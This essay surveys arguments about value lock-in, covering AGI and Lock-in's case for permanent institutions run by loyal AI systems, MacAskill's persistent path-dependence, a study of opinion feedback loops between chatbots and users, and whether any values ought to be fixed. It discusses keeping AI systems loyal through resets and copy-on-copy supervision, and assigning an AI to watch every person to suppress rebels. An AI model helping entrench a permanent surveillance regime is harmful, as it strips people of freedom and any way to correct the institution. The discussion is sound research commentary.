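An institution that wants to keep its goals forever first needs an exact record of them. Writing leaves too much out. The Bible's writers, for example, didn't record enough of their views for anyone to find out what they would have thought about a dilemma created by modern technology. A future institution could instead store whole minds, such as digital copies of its founders or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with them. When a new dilemma arose, the institution could start up one of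 these minds and ask what it thought.

The institution would then have to protect the record from small errors. Suppose each copy of a binary digit has a 1 per cent chance of damage before the next check, and the computer keeps whichever value most copies show. With three copies, the chance of keeping the wrong value is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 1 in 3,400. With five copies, it is about 1 in 100,000. More efficient error-correcting codes do better still. The method relies on errors being independent, but a meteor hitting the computer could damage every copy at once, so the institution would also keep copies in many different places. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy the record.

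The institution would also need AI systems that pursued the stored goals. Nobody yet knows how to build these reliably, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem, because the systems need not be smarter than people and an institution without rivals could use slow, expensive methods to check them. If loyal AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, there would be nobody to carry out a coup. The systems wouldn't age, so succession wouldn't be a problem either.

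The remaining threats to the institution are disasters and enemies. An asteroid or a supervolcano threatens humanity mainly by filling the air with dust and killing the plants we eat, but machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. The institution could guard against rebels by assigning an AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain uses cost roughly $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year per person. A hundredfold fall in price would reduce this to $876, and the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade.

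Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the arguments about storage and defence solid. They are less sure about building loyal systems and keeping them loyal, because they can't identify every way an AI's values might change. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society could achieve that by stagnating completely. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if no aliens intervene, and they expect this claim to deserve a probability of at least 20 per cent.

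All of this assumes that an institution already dominates the world. A world divided among rivals would still have wars and competition, and the argument about surveillance wouldn't apply to it. The authors think a dominant institution could arise if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create one, but that getting them to agree may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

### Goals that change as a mind learns

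A perfectly copied mind can still change when it runs. An AI in charge of a country has to learn new facts and new ways of doing things. If its goals were stored in a separate file, it could learn these without changing them. But human values seem to be spread through habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, which experience alters. If an AI's values were like ours, governing a country for a century might change them.

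A reader on the EA Forum pointed out that lock-in would be the default if an AI's values were stored in a separate file, and asked whether *AGI and Lock-in* therefore assumed that values would be spread throughout the system. The reply was that it mostly did. The paper proposes that the institution should often reset its AI systems to an earlier state and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For an important decision, the institution could start several fresh copies of the original mind, describe the situation differently to each, and let them discuss it.

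A fresh copy still has to learn about the situation before it can judge it, and that learning could change its values. If the copies disagreed depending on which arguments they heard first, it might be unclear what the original values implied. A sufficiently cautious institution could then keep its systems away from the arguments that caused these problems, or stop all philosophical inquiry. Even incoherent values might survive this way, because nobody would be allowed to discover the incoherence.

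This is a plausible way to keep values fixed, but it works by keeping information out. The institution would be like the hermit with false beliefs and no visitors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also admit that institutions willing to pursue philosophy might all end up with similar values, perhaps because there are moral truths to find. In that case, an institution could keep some values only by refusing to think about them.

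### Lock-in that builds on itself

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape now but may set in a beautiful or a deformed shape. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of his claims contentious: that society is still malleable, that people can shape its future values, and that history tends to move from early plasticity to later rigidity. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson interprets MacAskill as worrying about a time when the values that control actions stop changing.

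By 2025 MacAskill found "lock-in" an awkward term because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. In some of the cases that worry him most, people in power could change their values but never do. Society might also keep changing along a path that an early event had largely determined. He now prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An event has this effect if it could easily have gone differently and will predictably make the future better or worse for about as long as civilisation lasts.

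Forethought's essay describes several ways values could become locked in. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Parents or governments might design the next generation to share their values. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and MacAskill thinks that moral progress may depend on new people in the same way.

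A government could gain permanent control in stages. If it was secure for ten years, it could use them to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government with a 10 per cent chance of falling in each period will probably survive the first few, but its chance of surviving ten is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and its chance of surviving for ever is zero. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, its chance of never falling is about 81 per cent. The government therefore has to become safer as well as plan further ahead. MacAskill expects technology to make this possible by ending ageing and allowing rulers to predict threats.

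He estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in the future's expected value by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking over. He doesn't derive this figure from a model. Some people expect history to stay as turbulent as it has been, and he replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles in a slot. But we know the ball will stop because friction slows it. His case for lock-in depends on whether the technologies he describes would similarly slow change in a society until it stops.

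### Feedback between people and chatbots

People could also lock in a belief without intending to. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this could happen if language models learn opinions from their users and repeat those opinions back.

Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all estimating an unknown number. Each person keeps taking new measurements, which are noisy but correct on average. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and announces the result, and each person combines the announcement with her own measurements. She treats the announcement as independent evidence, although her own earlier belief went into it, so she counts that belief twice. The AI then learns from her new belief, and the double counting continues.

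Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting a belief as much as one's own. On each trip from the AI to the people and back, the weight of an old piece of evidence is multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

With 100 people and weights of 0.05, the product is 0.25, so old errors fade and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. With weights of 0.2 it is 4, so an early error counts four times as much after each trip. New measurements keep arriving, but their total weight grows only steadily, too slowly to outweigh the early error. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain not to converge on the truth when the product is greater than 1, which for 100 people requires weights just above 0.1.

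The people in this model become almost as hard to persuade as an agent that is already certain, even though they keep collecting good evidence. They don't know that the AI has been learning from them. If they knew this and allowed for it, they could avoid the double counting. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust each member of a large group less, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

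They then ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people and an authority whom those people consulted. The simulated people started with opinions from an online debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority was supposed to be an expert but took its views from the group. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. The average opinion on whether people would remember the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring moved from near the middle to about 0.9. The simulation doesn't test whether evidence could change people's minds after they agree, because nobody in it received new evidence. Using the same model to play everyone may also have pushed their opinions in the same direction.

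Qiu and colleagues looked for the effect in real conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend also turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which fits the idea that versions trained on more recent human data strengthen the loop. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after an update, but only two reached statistical significance.

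Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and aren't sure why the drops occurred. Less varied messages also don't necessarily mean that users' beliefs have become fixed. Users may have learned which requests a chatbot handles well and stopped trying others, without becoming any harder to persuade.

### Whether to fix any values

The main objection to lock-in is that it would probably come too early. If Congress had been able to make the Corwin amendment truly permanent in 1861, it would have protected slavery forever. People today may be making equally serious mistakes without knowing it. MacAskill says that if lock-in is inevitable, we should try to make the surviving values open-minded and "morally exploratory", but that it would be better to remove the risk altogether. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes this passage as an example of political obtuseness,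 which it attributes to his neglect of conscience.

A society that locks in no values leaves room for someone else to lock in terrible ones. The drafters of the German Basic Law had seen a democracy give way to a dictatorship. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values out permanently, and that people might reasonably want to lock in basic human rights or a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. MacAskill also sees the force of this argument, but points out that a fascist could use the same reasoning to protect his regime from democrats. Everyone therefore has a motive to lock in their own values, and the argument doesn't establish whose values deserve it.

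A society could try to lock in only the conditions under which it changes its mind. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests an institution that resists all change except from a few sources it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. In Toby Ord's similar proposal, the long reflection, humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then take as long as it needed to decide what to do with the future. Hanson has objected that only a powerful world government could hold back competition and change for so long, and that it might never give up its power. This is a serious problem because the rules of the reflection would themselves be a kind of lock-in, adopted before the reflection began.

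In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed having an AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would then act where those wishes agreed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. It resembles Railton's informed adviser, but for everyone at once, and it faces the same objections. Informed people might disagree, and what each of them wanted could depend on the order in which the AI imagined them learning things. A whole population might also care as little about its informed wishes as Rosati's tactless woman does about hers. Yudkowsky meant the procedure as a starting point that people's extrapolated wishes could replace, so he wasn't proposing to lock in its first answer.

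### Fixing values after reflection

If a society had complete information when it locked in its values, the objection that it had acted too early would not apply. But the lock would have an effect only if people would otherwise have changed those values, and whether preventing that change is good or bad depends on why they would have made it.

If agents who lock in their values would otherwise have changed them because of a new fact or argument, their information wasn't complete, and the lock preserves a mistake. If someone would otherwise have drugged them or rewritten their preferences, the lock protects them. And if they had no basis for ranking two ways of life, as Ruth had none for ranking her two jobs, the lock stops them from switching to a life that is no worse. They might accept that restriction so that they can plan.

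The founders' descendants have a stronger complaint. They might know everything their ancestors knew and still want something different, because complete information doesn't guarantee shared desires. The founders' reflection could explain their choice, but it wouldn't obviously give them the right to choose for people who came a million years later. A society whose members lived forever and had no children would avoid this problem, but it would also lose the newcomers on whom moral progress may depend.

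A society would also have to know that its reflection was complete before it could safely lock in the result. A long period without new arguments wouldn't prove this, because an institution that had banned philosophy would also see no new arguments.
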